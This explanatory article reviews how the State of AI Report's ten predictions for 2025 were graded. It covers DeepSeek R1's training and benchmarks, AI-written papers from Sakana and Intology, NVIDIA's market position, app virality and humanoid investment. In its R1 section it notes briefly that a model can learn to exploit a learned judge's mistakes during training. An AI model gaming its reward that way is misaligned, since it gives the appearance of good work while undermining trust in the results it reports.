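# The State of AI Report's 2024 predictions for 2025 and how they were graded

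## The ten predictions and how they were graded

The State of AI Report is a free yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence that the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich has published since 2018. His firm, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies. Each edition covers a year of research, business, politics and safety work, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months. Benaich and his team grade those predictions in the following edition. Ian Hogarth, also an investor, co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022. He had taken a UK government post by the time TIME (2023) covered the next edition.

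Benaich wrote the 10 October 2024 edition with Alex Chalmers, Air Street's platform lead, who had earlier advised technology companies and investors on policy. Benaich's reference text on the *State of AI Report* website lists him as the sole author from 2023 on, but the 2024 deck introduces two authors and ends with both names.

Benaich and Chalmers (2024) declare "a number of conflicts of interest" on one of the last slides of *State of AI Report*. They invest in or advise, personally or through funds, some of the companies whose work they cite, and they refer readers to Air Street's portfolio page for the names. Some of the holdings bear on two of the ten predictions, one about robots and one about video games. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions his investments in the robotics company Sereact and in Odyssey, whose models learn to control robots, cars and games. Neither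 prediction looks like an attempt to promote a holding, since both missed and one was a robotics investor's forecast that money for humanoid robots would dry up.

The predictions below are slightly shortened and follow the order of the slide. The grades come from the published scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

| No. | Prediction for October 2024 to October 2025 | Grade |
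|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sovereign state's investment of $10B or more in a large US AI lab invokes a national security review | Partial |
| 2 | An app or website created solely by someone with no coding ability goes viral (e.g. App Store Top 100) | Hit |
| 3 | Frontier labs make meaningful changes to data collection after cases begin reaching trial | Hit |
| 4 | Early EU AI Act implementation ends up softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they have overreached | Partial |
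| 5 | An open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 surpasses it across a range of reasoning benchmarks | Hit |
| 6 | Challengers fail to make any meaningful dent in NVIDIA's market position | Hit |
| 7 | Investment in humanoids trails off as companies struggle to achieve product-market fit | Miss |
| 8 | Strong results from Apple's on-device research accelerate momentum around personal on-device AI | Miss |
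| 9 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an AI Scientist | Hit |
| 10 | A video game based around interacting with generative-AI elements achieves break-out status | Miss |

In these predictions, frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI's o1, new that autumn, was a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI runs on. On-device AI runs on the phone instead of in a data centre. "AI Scientist" is a system from the company Sakana AI that produces research papers. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI.

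### The grading rules

In *How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?* (2026), Benaich's team explains how it grades its own predictions. Each prediction has about a year to come true. In the next edition, the team grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial means that the direction was right but a specific condition failed. For example, the event was a different size than predicted, the trend came through a different actor, or a figure approached the threshold without crossing it.

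Under the method, a reader should also be able to check each prediction against "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The 2024 list only partly meets this standard. Its one hard number is the $10B in the first prediction, since the App Store Top 100 in the second is only an example. Elsewhere, the grades depend on phrases like "softer than anticipated", "trail off" and "break-out status", and in two predictions on the word "meaningful", all of which leave the grader a lot of discretion.

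Several predictions also tie an event to a cause. Number 4 predicts a soft start for the EU law because lawmakers worry that they went too far, and number 8 predicts that Apple's research will drive momentum in on-device AI. The grade could depend on the event alone or on the cause as well. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) takes the strict view when discussing the following year's list, arguing that keeping every part of a prediction makes the grading a test of "the actual claim rather than a looser thematic match".

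The distinction between a partial and a miss is also inconsistent. Under the team's definition, a prediction that gets the trend right but the actor wrong earns a partial. On the same page, the team calls the Apple prediction its cleanest example of "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", but it graded that prediction a miss on the scorecard, which is harsher than its definition required.

The authors grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". The group had partly changed by October 2025, when Benaich's launch letter for that year's edition (Air Street Press, 2025) thanked three collaborators but not Chalmers. Outside readers thought the grading was, if anything, strict. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called it "tough but fair" and quoted the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,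 who would not have objected if the authors had claimed seven or eight out of ten. Manifold's betting market *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* tied each of its ten answers to the report's own ruling, and its creator apologised in advance for any frustration this might cause.

### The score and the longer record

Five of the ten predictions were hits, a strict hit rate of 50%. Counting each of the two partials as half a hit raises the score to 60%. Benaich used the strict figure in the launch letter, writing "we scored 5/10".

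The scorecard now lists predictions 1 and 4 as partials, but when Mowshowitz went through the grades that autumn, he gave the team's verdict on both as "No". He may have simplified a partial to a no, or the grades may have changed later, although under the team's rules verdicts are "never quietly revised". The launch letter's count of five out of ten fits both explanations. The difference affects only the half-credit score, which would fall from 60% to 50% if both predictions were graded "No".

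The 2023 list had the same result as the 2024 list, with five hits, two partials and three misses. The 2025 list, graded in the edition of 8 October 2026, had two hits, five partials and three misses, or 20% on the strict count and 45% with half credit. Across all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the State of AI Report's accuracy page lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, or 48% on the strict count and 57% with half credit. The 2024 list is within a few points of this average on both measures.

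Differences between single years are weak evidence of a change in the forecasters' skill, because the lists are so short. If every prediction independently had a 48% chance of a hit, a list of ten would still produce two hits or fewer about 7% of the time.

Splitting the record by subject makes the small samples even smaller, but the pattern is suggestive. With half credit, predictions from the 2018 to 2024 lists scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, which had four predictions apiece. The team attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. It cites a 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which was graded a miss after one year but later came true.

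### Whether the wording stays fixed

The team writes on the accuracy page that "the original wording is never edited after publication". This is true of the 2024 list, where all ten sentences on the scorecard match the slide word for word, as does the copy Manifold carried while the forecasts were still open.

The wording of one prediction from the 2023 list changed when it was graded. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, Chalmers and colleagues, 2023) predicted that a large AI company, such as OpenAI, "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". (Inference is the running of a trained model.) A year later, Benaich and Chalmers's grading slide said "acquires or builds", and they marked the prediction YES. They cited reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was raising huge sums for the purpose, and continued improvements by Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to their own chips,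 none of which is an acquisition. Traders in a Manifold market that used the original wording, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip company*, at one point put the chance at 31%.

So the added words very probably turned a miss into a hit. Without them, the 2023 list has four hits, or 40% under strict grading and 50% with half credit. The overall record falls only from 48% to 46% under strict grading and from 57% to 56% with half credit. The scorecard has a short note about the change but still presents the broadened sentence as the prediction. Benaich (2024) gives the case against such changes on the archive page for the following edition, *State of AI Report 2024*, where he argues for sticking to the thresholds first set, since a looser claim substituted later would be easier to meet.

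A second prediction seems to have been reworded, this time in a way that made it harder to meet, if Mowshowitz's copy of the original is accurate. He quoted it as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation" and remarked on how much he liked the word "unconstitutional", so he is unlikely to have miscopied it. On the State of AI Report's scorecard, the order has to be one "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", the US Supreme Court, which is much less likely to happen within a year. The report graded the prediction a partial because there was no such ruling.

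### What a count of hits leaves out

None of the ten predictions came with a probability, and this limits what anyone can learn from the score, however careful the grading.

The 2024 list doesn't state probabilities, so it can't be used to measure calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and what happens. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. If two people both signed the list, one privately giving each prediction a 50% chance and the other 90%, both would have five hits out of ten. A common way to tell them apart is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The first person would score 0.25, and the second would score (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.41, which is much worse because of overconfidence.

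It is just as hard to tell afterwards how difficult a prediction was. In the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, Benaich's team picks the prediction of an open rival to o1 as its best ever "by degree of difficulty". Mowshowitz considered the same prediction "an easy call". A probability recorded in October 2024 would have largely settled the disagreement, but there isn't one. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its record, because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, and predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". That is a reasonable defence of the list as a whole, but not of number 6, on NVIDIA's rivals, which comes close to predicting that nothing unusual happens.

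For the 2025 list, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's model GPT-5-Pro to estimate the probability of each prediction coming true, and those estimates gave an expected score of 3.1 out of ten. Given that figure, the drop from five hits the year before to two hits and five partials may simply mean that the later list was harder.

The grades also don't show how wrong a prediction was. The report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but by the scorecard's figures it more than doubled during the window, from $1.4B to $3B. The prediction would presumably still have been graded a miss if investment had risen by only a few per cent.

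Numerical forecasts show how far off a prediction was, and in which direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey opened on 30 November 2024, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), about seven weeks after the State of AI Report came out. The median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real software problems, was 88%. The result was 80.9%, so the typical respondent was about seven points too optimistic. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, so the forecast was 20 points too low. Respondents missed by the most on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16B, and the figure was $30.4B.

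In the State of AI format, the coding forecast's grade would depend on the threshold chosen. "A model passes 75%" would be a hit and "a model passes 88%" would be a partial or a miss, even though one person could have written either with the same expectations.

This comparison is between formats and is only weak evidence of who forecasts better. Many of the survey's questions came with a current score and a trend to extend, which nobody had for a viral app or a national security review. But the survey also had yes-or-no questions, which were much closer to the ten predictions, and respondents answered those with probabilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Both happened.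 A scorecard would record the two events identically, but the probabilities show that most respondents had not expected the second.

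## An open rival to o1 and a paper written by AI

Two of the five hits are about research. Number 5 predicted an open rival to o1, and number 9 predicted a paper written by AI. Both grades are right, but in each case Benaich's team cited evidence that doesn't quite meet the prediction's wording, and better evidence appeared later in the window.

### Which o1, and how DeepSeek trained its rival

Prediction 5 required an open-source model to beat o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks" by 9 October 2025. It didn't specify which of the several versions of o1 counted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), dated 12 September, announced the release of only an early version, o1-preview, but also gave scores for a stronger o1 that the company was still preparing. On AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems and the unreleased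 model solved 74.4%.

The full o1 reached ChatGPT in early December. On 17 December OpenAI (2024) began offering developers a newly trained version, o1-2024-12-17, which scored 79.2% on the same exam. So o1 had improved twice by the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over three months into the window. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares R1 with the 17 December version of o1, a better model than any Benaich and Chalmers could have tried when they wrote the prediction.

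DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for the good ones and becomes more likely to produce answers like them. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the clearest account. DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For maths, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

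In this training, the model answers each question 16 times. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much the model may change at each step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the useful problems are the ones the model can solve some of the time.

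DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes in long training runs. R1-Zero, a first model trained with the checkable rewards alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps without being shown how. The answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand readable worked examples at the start, a round of ordinary training on about 800,000 samples in the middle, and a second round of reinforcement learning at the end.

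### Whether R1 surpassed o1

DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports instead of running the model itself, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. The table includes all ten tests for which *DeepSeek-R1* lists scores for both models. The figures are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating and DROP, which uses a similar 0-to-100 score.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 (December 2024) | R1's lead |
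|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Olympiad qualifying maths | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 | +2.5 |
| DROP | Reading with simple arithmetic | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
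| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 | −32 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 |

R1 is ahead on five tests and o1 on the other five. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives R1 five wins out of 11, which is the same tally if Codeforces counts twice, once for the rating and once for the percentile. SimpleQA shouldn't weigh much here, since it tests recall and not reasoning. (OpenAI's own December figure for o1 on it is 42.6, still well ahead of R1.)

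On the scorecard, Benaich's team marks the prediction correct and cites AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, the three tests where R1's lead over o1 is smallest. R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME is about a tenth of one problem in a 15-problem exam. Its 0.3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is one or two problems out of 500, and a score near 49% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of problems alone. A rerun could easily reverse the order. DeepSeek called R1's performance "comparable" to o1's, a weaker claim than the scorecard's "outperforms". In its later list of successful predictions, the State of AI Report says more carefully that R1 "reported results above" o1.

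Independent measurements put the January R1 slightly behind o1. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77% and the January R1 scored 69%, according to Epoch AI's profiles *o1* and *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, the second of which also covers the January model. The January R1 also trailed o1 on the hardest MATH problems, by 93% to 95%, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, by 16% to 31%. On Epoch's overall capability index, o1 scores 141 and the January R1 scores 139.

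On this evidence, R1 matched o1 but did not surpass it. If the grade rested only on R1's January results against the December o1, "partial" would have been fairer.

One defence of grading the prediction a hit is that "o1" in October 2024 could only have meant the model OpenAI had described in September. R1 beat that model's published scores by 5.4 points on AIME and 2.5 on competition maths, but was 5.8 points behind on GPQA Diamond. It led o1-preview, the only version the public could then use, by about 35 points on AIME, but was still slightly behind on GPQA Diamond. This reading of the prediction is reasonable, but it is generous because forecasters knew that a better o1 was coming.

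The better defence is R1-0528, the new version of R1 that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, combines seven evaluations into one index, on which o1 scored 62, the January R1 scored 60 and R1-0528 scored 68. o1's successor, o3, scored 70. R1-0528 improved most on the January version in competition maths and code generation. It had a clear lead over o1 across a range of tests more than four months before the prediction window closed.

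R1-0528 did not beat o1 on every measure. The two tied at 141 on Epoch's index. R1-0528 led by 97% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems but trailed by 21% to 31% on ARC-AGI-1. The LessWrong essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that, on the tasks it used, neither R1-0528 nor Alibaba's Qwen3 had caught up with o1 some 11 months after the preview came out. OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but compared them with its newer o3 and o4-mini models instead of o1.

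A prediction about "a range" of benchmarks doesn't require a win on all of them, so R1-0528 is enough for the hit.

### Open weights and open source

R1 is only partly "open source", the term used in the prediction. DeepSeek published the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, for R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's output. According to the copy of the model card hosted by the software company Modular, R1 comes under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use, modification and the training of other models on its answers. DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the training code.

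In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can get a program's source code, change it and rebuild the program. The closest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and code as well as the weights. R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss all fail that standard, so applying it would mean that no model fulfilled the prediction.

Benaich and Chalmers probably didn't mean anything so strict. DeepSeek itself wrote that it had "open-sourced" the models, and most of the industry uses the term the same way. When Benaich's team graded a later prediction, about a major lab "open-sourcing frontier models", it also counted the release of weights by Poolside and NVIDIA as enough. So the looser meaning is the right one for grading, though "open-weight" would have been more accurate.

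R1 may have been the closest that open models have come to the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its index, and in May 2026 it found an average of four months since the start of that year. An October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. None of this affects the grade, because the prediction set a fixed target that has since become easy to meet. The full o1 ranked first of the 86 models that Epoch AI tracked when it came out, and it now ranks 124th of 248.

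### How the AI Scientist wrote its paper

Prediction 9 was that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a research paper generated by "an AI Scientist". Sakana AI's first AI Scientist, which had appeared a few months before the prediction, needed people to write a starting program for each new topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that works without a starting program.

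The system begins with a broad theme and proposes ideas in roughly the form of a grant application, with a hypothesis and a list of experiments. It searches a database of papers to check whether an idea is new. It then runs the experiments in four stages. It builds a simple working version, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally removes parts one at a time to find out which matter.

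Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. For each attempt, a language model writes a plan and code, which the system runs immediately. If the code crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it later. If it works, the system plots the results, and a second model that can read images checks the plots for problems such as missing labels. The system runs several attempts in parallel, refines the more promising ones, and starts the next stage from the best one. It repeats the best experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. It then writes the whole manuscript in one pass and revises it.

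Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative and surprising results in deep learning. No human edited the papers' code, figures or text, but people gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then changed the instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and finance, which led to about twenty more. From these they picked three, ran each several times, and chose the best manuscript for each.

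Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They add that the same papers would have existed without it, among many others. That reasonably answers doubts about whether AI generated the papers, which is all the prediction requires about authorship. It doesn't help in judging how good the system was, because the reviewers saw only its best work. The team says it was testing whether at least one paper could pass peer review, and did not measure how often that would happen.

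### What the reviewers saw

The workshop received 43 submissions, including Sakana's three. The reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Of the other two, one on detecting crop pests scored 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled data scored 3, 3 and 3, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*.

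The workshop was easier to get into than the main ICLR conference. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the account of the experiment published in *Nature*, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, against 32% for the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in about 97% of the time, and about two would get in on average. Sakana's single acceptance is therefore roughly half of what three typical submissions would achieve.

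The successful paper tested a way to help a neural network handle new combinations of things it has already learned. The method penalised the network when its internal representation changed a lot from one step of the input to the next. It didn't work, but the workshop focused on negative results.

The team checked the paper and its code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. One figure caption described its graph incorrectly. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who invented it in 1997. It described the penalty badly, and the team worried that readers would misunderstand which part of the network it applied to. One of the two reviewers whose reviews were published made this mistake and gave the paper a 7. The other recommended acceptance with a confidence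 of 2, which means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

The review was genuine but light. The team thought the paper deserved a place at the workshop, but that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### Whether the workshop accepted it

Before submitting, Sakana had agreed with the workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership to withdraw any AI-generated paper that was accepted. It did not want to set a precedent before the research community had decided whether it wanted such papers in its official record.

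Because of this agreement, the review ended before its last step, in which the organisers normally look at the reviewers' scores and make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that this step was skipped and that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The announcement's title is wrong, since the paper was never published.

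The scorecard's reason, that the paper "was accepted at an ICLR workshop", is not strictly true. The reviewers recommended it and the organisers would probably have accepted it, but Sakana withdrew it first. Benaich's team has since said, more accurately, that the paper "cleared" the review threshold before it was withdrawn. A grader who applied the team's own rule of testing the actual claim could have given the prediction a partial.

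### Zochi and the papers that followed

The grade doesn't have to depend on Sakana's paper, because a stronger case appeared within a few months. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025) announced that ACL, the leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by the company's research system, Zochi, for its main proceedings. The paper is about testing the safeguards of language models. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%. Zochi's paper scored 4 in the final stage of review, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

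People did more of the work on this paper than on Sakana's. Intology gave Zochi only a general research area, and the company says the system found the specific idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. But humans made the figures, fixed the formatting and minor errors, and checked the results and code before submission. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers, which can matter a lot at a conference like ACL. The listed authors are human because Intology thinks AI systems belong in the acknowledgements.

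Sakana's paper was entirely the work of an AI but was never formally accepted, while Zochi's was accepted but had some human help. I think most graders would agree that rejecting both is too strict, because "generated by" normally allows for someone else drawing the figures.

 

The word "an" in "an AI Scientist" suggests that the prediction covers a kind of system, of which Sakana's was the best-known example, and Intology calls Zochi an "Artificial Scientist". The capital letters raise a smaller doubt, since they could restrict the prediction to Sakana's system. ACL is a conference on language rather than machine learning in general, but most of its papers now use machine learning, and few people in the field would deny that it is a major venue.

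There were also weaker cases at ICLR 2025. Intology says earlier versions of its system had papers at workshops there. Sakana AI mentions another group whose partly AI-written papers got into the Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops. Humans wrote the related-work sections and polished the language, and on average the reviewers recommended rejection. Zochi's paper and these cases are enough to count the prediction as correct, even without Sakana's paper.

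By late 2026 the argument had moved from whether AI can get a paper through peer review to how much its findings matter. Lu and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's papers improved steadily as it used newer language models. They measured this with an automated reviewer, which agreed with ICLR's decisions on 2025 papers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. With the newest models they tried, the average paper came close to workshop standard. Those models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of the limits of current systems.

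Benaich's team raised its own target too. Its 2025 list predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from the hypothesis to the paper. The State of AI Report graded this as partially correct in October 2026. There were reported discoveries from Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist, but no broad agreement that they were significant. For 2027, Benaich's team predicts that a group of autonomous AI agents will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given the same time and computing power.

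## Apps, chips, robots, phones and games

Predictions 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 are about products and markets. Their loose wording hardly matters for the chip and robot predictions, because the outcomes were so lopsided that any sensible threshold gives the same grade. It matters more for the app and game predictions.

### An app by someone who can't code

Benaich's team graded prediction 2 a hit because of Formula Bot, a website that turns plain descriptions of spreadsheet tasks into Excel formulas. According to the State of AI Report scorecard, the site drew 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months. Both happened at least a year before Benaich and Chalmers made the prediction.

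David Bressler, who worked in marketing analytics, built the first version in a few days while on paternity leave. He used Bubble, a service for building web applications from visual parts without writing code. The page had a box for the request, a button, and a box for the answer, which came from an OpenAI model. In Indie Hackers' *Getting serious about marketing after hitting $500k ARR*, Bressler recalls sharing it on Reddit's Excel forum before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Popolizio, in *900K Users As A Bootstrapped Solopreneur*, dates the launch to September 2022. Bubble (2025) puts the paternity leave in 2023. The grade doesn't depend on which date is right, because No Code MBA's *No code success story* (2023), last updated on 8 September 2023, already has both of the scorecard's figures, and the window opened 13 months later.

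Formula Bot would have been an excellent match for the prediction if Benaich had made it in October 2021. A second account by Indie Hackers puts the visitors from Reddit at 81,000, which most people would still call viral. "Solely" is a little more doubtful, because other people wrote the code for the spreadsheet add-ons, as Bressler says in No Code MBA's *Growing Excelformulabot to $30,000 in just 3 months*, and two hired developers now work on the site for about 20 hours a week. But Bressler alone made the page that spread on Reddit. It had no login because he didn't know how to set one up, which helped it spread and left him with an OpenAI bill of several thousand dollars.

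Formula Bot is also not quite the kind of app that Benaich and Chalmers had in mind, because they expected AI to write the software. Air Street Press (2024) lists "generative software" among the subjects of that year's predictions, and their deck shows Anthropic's Claude and Vercel's v0 producing a playable Minesweeper from a single prompt. In Formula Bot, AI wrote the formulas and Bressler assembled the website by hand. The prediction doesn't mention AI, so this alone wouldn't stop Formula Bot from counting as a hit, but it does make the app poor evidence of a trend toward AI-written software.

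Better candidates are among the apps that people "vibe coded" in 2025 by describing what they wanted to an AI model and using the code it wrote. The best known that spring, a browser flight game by Pieter Levels, went viral, but Levels is an experienced programmer. Sabrine Matos, a Brazilian marketer without a technical background, used the AI app builder Lovable to make Plinq, which lets women check a man's criminal record. Plushcap reports that it gained more than 10,000 users in three months, a tenth of what Formula Bot attracted in one night. Starter Story's *I vibe coded a $17K/month mobile app* (2025) describes a wrestling-coaching app by an 18-year-old student who had never coded, but the app's income doesn't show that it went viral.

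A much clearer case came almost six months after the window closed. Derrick Downey Jr., known online for his squirrel videos, vibe coded DualShot Recorder, an iPhone app that films in portrait and landscape at the same time. It took 12 hours to reach the top of the App Store's list of paid apps, according to Johnson's *How the internet’s favorite squirrel dad made the hottest camera app* (2026). Gizchina's *A Simple Camera App for iPhone Dominates the U.S. App Store* (2026) gives the launch date as 1 April 2026.

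Benaich's team has previously graded predictions that came true late as misses, as with the billion-dollar training run. On the published evidence, prediction 2 should also be a miss, or at best a partial if the grader counts a success as small as Plinq. Formula Bot doesn't justify a hit, but a single well-known app from the right twelve months would, and "go viral" is loose enough that someone may know of one.

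Building an app has since become easier than finding users for it. App Store submissions doubled in 2026 but downloads didn't keep pace, according to *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026). Bressler had seen that quality can have little to do with whether an app succeeds. Another company released an Excel tool on Reddit in the same week as Formula Bot, and it didn't take off, even though Bressler said it was more accurate and had more features.

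### NVIDIA and its challengers

Prediction 6 was that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in NVIDIA's position. Benaich and Chalmers thought only regulation, a supply problem or a change in how researchers build AI could threaten the company. Its start-up competitors were tiny. Cerebras, one of the most successful, had revenue of $136M in the first half of 2024, 87% of it from one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42.

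Even so, the answer can depend on the choice of statistic. By one of the deck's own measures, AI research papers used NVIDIA's chips 19 times as often as those of all its rivals combined in 2023, and 11 times as often in 2024. The ratio fell partly because the number of papers using Google's TPUs, the chips Google designs for its own AI work, grew by 522%. Over the same period, NVIDIA's share of the total fell only from 95% to about 92%.

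Revenue is a better measure of market position, and in a year NVIDIA's data-centre revenue went from about nine times that of AMD, its nearest conventional rival, to about thirteen times. NVIDIA reported $41.1B in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2025, up 56% from $26.3B a year earlier. AMD reported $3.2B for the second quarter of 2025, up 14% from $2.8B, and its figure includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips.

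Google's TPUs are harder to compare because Google doesn't publish revenue for them. It uses many of them itself, including to train its Gemini models, and rents others out through its cloud service. TPUs that Google installs in place of NVIDIA chips don't appear in chip revenue figures, so those figures probably overstate NVIDIA's dominance. But Google was already doing this in October 2024, and the prediction was about whether rivals would gain ground. NVIDIA's sales rose 56%, so rivals would have needed very large gains to offset that growth.

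The most serious challenges to NVIDIA came around the end of the prediction window. On 6 October 2025, three days before it closed, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips drawing six gigawatts of power over several years, and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. Deliveries weren't due to start until the second half of 2026. Later that October, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's chips to as many as a million TPUs. These contracts could weaken NVIDIA's position in later years, but they couldn't have done so before the window closed, so the prediction was correctly graded a hit.

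By October 2026, NVIDIA was heading for a market value of $6 trillion, according to Benaich, about twice its value when he and Chalmers made the prediction. NVIDIA also reported more than $30B of revenue from governments' national AI projects in its 2026 financial year. Neither figure measures market share. In a market growing this fast, NVIDIA can double in value while its rivals grow too, so the prediction would be worth repeating only if it specified a market share or revenue ratio.

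### Money for humanoid robots

The State of AI Report calls its humanoid prediction "our worst recent miss". Its *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* gives investment totals of $1.4B for 2024 and roughly $3B for 2025, taken from a funding report by the robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. These totals cover calendar years, so they don't exactly match the prediction's window.

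One deal accounts for about a third of the 2025 total. In September 2025 the American company Figure closed a round of more than $1B at a valuation of $39B, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The investors included NVIDIA, Intel Capital and Salesforce. Without this round, the year's total would still have been close to $2B, roughly 40% above 2024, so the prediction would have missed anyway.

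Benaich and Chalmers had sensible reasons for doubting the robots themselves. In a follow-up essay, Air Street Press describes humanoids as expensive upfront, slower and less reliable than people, and dependent on maintenance and a cloud connection. Conventional robot arms could already do most warehouse jobs cheaply. The robots serving beer at a Tesla event that autumn were not acting autonomously. The essay also compares humanoids with self-driving cars, which companies said every year were about to have a breakthrough. Waymo needed fifteen years and over ten billion dollars before it began to succeed.

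The comparison with self-driving was actually a reason to expect plenty of funding for humanoids, even through years of disappointing robots. Investors kept funding self-driving cars long after the technology missed its deadlines. The 2024 deck reports a $1.05B round for the self-driving company Wayve and another $5B from Alphabet for Waymo.

The team reached much the same conclusion in its post-mortem. It had assumed that investors would keep funding humanoids only if the robots worked commercially. But investors were buying something closer to an option, a limited stake in a large but unlikely success. Suppose an investor thinks a company will be worth $1 trillion if general-purpose robots take off and nothing if they don't. Ignoring later fundraising and the years of waiting, a 3.9% chance of success is enough to justify a price of $39B. Weak sales this year barely affect that calculation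 unless they rule out the trillion-dollar outcome.

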